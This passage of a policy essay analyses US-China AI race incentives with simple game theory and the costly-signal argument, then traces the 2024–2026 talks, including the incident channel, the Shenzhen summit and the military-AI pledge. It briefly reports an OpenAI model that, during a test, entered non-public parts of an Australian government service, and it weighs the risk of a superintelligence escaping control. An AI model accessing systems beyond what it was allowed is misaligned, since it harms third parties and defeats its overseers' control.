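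They concede that a rational state could still choose to race. In their example, the United States thinks its superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally bad. It therefore chooses the 10% risk. By the same arithmetic, even an imperfect agreement would be worth having if it brought the 20% below 10%.

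Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who share its assumptions. Jake Sullivan's military case for the chip controls does not depend on superintelligence, so he could accept everything in the paper without changing his policy. They are also optimistic about distinguishing a superintelligence project from civilian work. They expect such a project to need unusually large data centres, but acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make it harder to spot.

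Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to war. They think many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was close, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

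They also question Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down when it needed to make its systems safe. They think this would work only if American leaders were willing to give up some of the lead for safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a counterexample, but it used up only 19 days. Aschenbrenner's plan could take much longer, and the best open Chinese model trailed by just 93 days in early December 2026. With a lead of that size, Washington would not have much time to give up.

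Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race may help to create one. They call this a "hyperstition," a belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. American officials announce a race and invest to win it, Chinese officials see the investment as a threat and respond, and the response is taken as evidence that the race was real all along. This has already happened only if China is racing because of what Americans said or did. Beijing has answered American controls with its own controls and a harder push for Chinese chips, but nobody has shown that it has begun a race for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues present this as a danger still to come. They also doubt that Washington has consistently raced, since it let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

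### Restraint towards a state that wants dominance

Supporters of deterrence can accept this account of the spiral but object that it applies only to a rival that would stop if it felt safe. A government that wants to dominate others will use their restraint to get ahead. Jervis, a leading theorist of the security dilemma, made this point himself. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War that fear can drag countries into conflict. They treated Hitler as the insecure leader of a country with limited grievances, and the resulting policy "helped destroy Europe."

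To see how strong this objection is, suppose again that there is a 30% chance that the rival seeks dominance, and that reassurance works perfectly on every rival that doesn't. The rival then has a 70% chance of showing restraint. That is above the threshold of 1/2 in the original game, but below the threshold of 5/6 that applies when falling behind alone is worth −4. In that second case, even with perfect reassurance, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance of facing a dominance-seeker is below 1/6.

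A state can make restraint less risky without learning anything about its rival's motives. Jervis argued that countries that can withstand being cheated do not have to act on their first suspicion. If the United States could detect a Chinese race early and recover most of the lost ground, holding back alone might be worth −1 instead of −4. The threshold for holding back would fall to a 2/3 chance that China does the same, so a 70% chance would be enough. Inspections, a secure supply of chips and laboratories that can speed up quickly all help in this way, and hawks could support all three.

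The objection shows only that a country holding back alone would lose to a state bent on dominance, which is less than some hawks want it to prove. Racing such a state could still end badly, because a superintelligence that nobody controls is dangerous whichever country builds it. Hawks who accept that danger have to argue that losing to China would be even worse, or that American engineers are more likely than Chinese ones to keep control.

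In Jervis's account, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent after the Napoleonic Wars because, as an island, it had time to respond once an enemy had shown what it wanted. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger by then, so it interfered in other countries early and often. If AI knowledge leaks as quickly as Arbel and Tokson believe, the United States is in Britain's position and can afford to wait for clearer evidence of China's aims. But if AI that improves itself can turn a few months' lead into control over everyone else, both countries would be in grave danger if they waited, as Austria would have been.

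## Talks between Washington and Beijing on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in May 2024. Since then, their presidents have agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Talks give each government a way to find out whether it has misjudged the other. But a government that wanted to dominate would also attend meetings and sign statements, so each promise has to be judged by how much it reveals about that government's intentions.

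### When a promise is worth believing

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that states that distrust each other need costly signals to become less suspicious. These are steps that a state with good intentions would take but one with bad intentions would lose too much by taking. One of his examples was Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade the West would have wanted to keep those tanks there.

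Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival seeks dominance and a 70% chance that it is acting out of fear. A promise that ambitious and frightened rivals are equally likely to make would not change that estimate. Opening the rival's largest data centres to foreign inspectors would change it if 60% of frightened rivals would do so but only 10% of ambitious ones. Out of 100 rivals, 42 frightened and three ambitious ones would let the inspectors in, so the chance of facing an ambitious rival would fall to 3/45, or about 7%. If the rival refused, the chance would rise to 27/55, or about 49%.

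To be useful, a signal of peaceful intent has to hurt a state that wants dominance more than a frightened one. A large sacrifice isn't enough if it is the same for both. In the game between two states described earlier, a frightened state that persuades its rival to hold back gets 3 instead of 1, while a state that wants dominance gets 4 instead of 1 because it then races alone. If sending the signal took 2.5 from either state, only the one that wants dominance would still gain from it. Accepting inspectors would be a better signal, because they could ruin a secret project but would only be a nuisance to a laboratory with nothing to hide.

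For a step to show goodwill, the other side must also be unable to explain it by self-interest. Beijing had little reason to take Trump's offer of H200 chips as a sign of goodwill, for example, because his officials had said openly how the sales would benefit the United States.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, though both governments said they were satisfied with the exchange of views. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. Neither government had to give up anything to attend, so each learned little about the other's aims.

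The choice of delegates may also have hurt the meeting. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the talks stalled and calls for future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. By Kydd's test, the promise was very weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because a leader who wanted to dominate the world would be at least as keen as anyone else to keep that decision in his own hands. The statement also included no way to check compliance. It may still have some effect inside China, where an officer who wanted to automate a launch decision would now have to argue against Xi's public position.

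### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Fudan CGAIG (2026), a research centre at Fudan University, thought the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The summit's other main result was a new Board of Trade. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the board would cover goods such as farm products but leave out the most contentious subjects, including AI, advanced chips and export controls.

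Preparations for a second summit relied partly on private contacts. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

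Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and afterwards each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which match almost line by line:

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
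| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

According to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), Xi had accepted the American name for the technology. But Chinese state media kept calling it AI, including in Xinhua's short announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies that they had already held one, perhaps in New York.

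The disagreement over the purpose of the talks is more serious. In Yicai's Chinese account of the White House meeting, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds like a polite complaint about the chip controls. In the same account, Trump said they should keep talking about AI and cooperate more. Xinhua's English report, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (2026), includes Trump's emphasis on dialogue but omits his remark about more cooperation. Within days, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," as Stan reported. Chinese leaders have wanted global rules on AI since at least 2023, so the two governments started the dialogue with different goals for it.

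The leaders also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that these lower-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship.

### What the incident channel lacks

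In a speech reported on November 11, Bessent said that American officials would discuss "super intelligence" with the Chinese during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). He hoped the two sides would set up the channel together and compare how they test large models. He said the channel would let either government quickly and directly tell the other about a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He also expected to raise safety checks before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which China had listed in its public summary.

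As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

An incident in June 2026 shows how hard it would be to set a threshold. During an internal test, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for medical statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Nobody intended the intrusion and the victim was in a third country, so Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing. But if the model had entered a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials would have had to decide quickly whether the United States was attacking them.

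The recipient also has to believe the alert, since a government could launch a cyberattack on purpose and report it as an accident. By Kydd's reasoning, an alert would be more convincing if it included something an attacker would not want to give away, such as the model's activity logs or a way to block it. A laboratory might resist giving these to a rival country even after a real accident, so governments would need to agree beforehand on what an alert must contain.

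A channel also works only if both governments are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. Beijing had reason to be angry, but tensions would probably be just as high after a serious AI incident.

### What happened in Shenzhen

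Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention the new dialogue, the incident channel or military AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

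Bessent and Trump described two agreements that Xinhua did not report. On 20 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Both claims are consistent with Xi's remark about human control.

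It is unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange. Neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions one. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri, the law professor who criticised the Regulation Sacrifice, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Bessent may have discussed AI with Chinese officials on the sidelines of the summit, as he had planned, without calling it a session of the dialogue.

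Neither government has explained how the military promise would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions," which leaves open what counts as major. A swarm of small drones that picks its own targets might not. The word "involved" is also vague. It could describe a commander who studies each strike or one who approves hundreds with a single click, and an outsider could not easily tell which. This promise requires giving up more than the nuclear one, because fast autonomous weapons could be a real advantage in battle. But that is true only if violations can be detected, since a country could otherwise keep the advantage by secretly breaking the promise.

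### Whether the talks favour China

Sceptics of the talks argue that China has given up nothing. It has agreed to exchange views and to set up a channel whose rules nobody has announced. Neither would stop it from racing to develop AI. The sceptics can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme. The convention had no inspections, so signing it did little to constrain the Soviet Union.

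They also worry that the United States would keep its promises more faithfully than China. If both countries agreed to delay risky models, American journalists, courts and company employees would probably expose any cheating by an American laboratory, while a Chinese laboratory would face less scrutiny. The delay would then mainly slow the United States, which is ahead. This is a reasonable objection to an agreement without inspections, but the talks have not slowed American companies so far. Washington tightened its chip controls the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

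A larger bargain could require the United States to give up more. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that the writer Sebastian Mallaby wants Washington to consider loosening chip controls in return for a safety pact. Such an offer could help persuade Beijing that Washington is not determined to hold China back, since a government with that aim would hate to make it. But the United States could not take back the chips it exported, and it might be unable to check whether China was keeping its promises. In the same article, the consultant Paul Triolo says that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes will make technical talks on safety harder.

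Supporters of the talks reply that much of this work doesn't require trust. The United States and the Soviet Union still regarded each other as enemies when they set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but neither wanted an accidental war. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) makes the same case for the institution's unofficial talks with Tsinghua University, which it says have lasted because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust. A warning channel could therefore be useful even if neither government trusted the other enough to stop racing.

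Many supporters of the talks want to keep the agenda small. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that experts compare methods for dealing with cyberattacks, misuse in weapons and unreliable systems, without negotiating an arms-control deal or discussing export controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information. A Chinese expert quoted in aisafetychina's *China, US launch AI dialogue* also wants a limited agenda, including incident reports and red lines for AI in nuclear command, but she said China would not accept being "folded passively" into safety frameworks written by the United States alone. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, complained that China had not published a clear agenda and was letting Washington shape the talks.

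Supporters of talks have a stronger case about accidents than about the race itself. Comparing test methods could help both countries catch dangerous flaws, but even an ambitious government would want reliable models, so its cooperation would reveal little about its aims. Both governments have the most reason to resist the proposals that would reveal more, such as inspections of large data centres.

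Britain wants to involve more countries in talks on AI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He plans to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reported, so Trump may refuse to join. Xi has less reason to object in principle, but signing would be credible evidence of his commitment only if the independent checks applied to China's laboratories.
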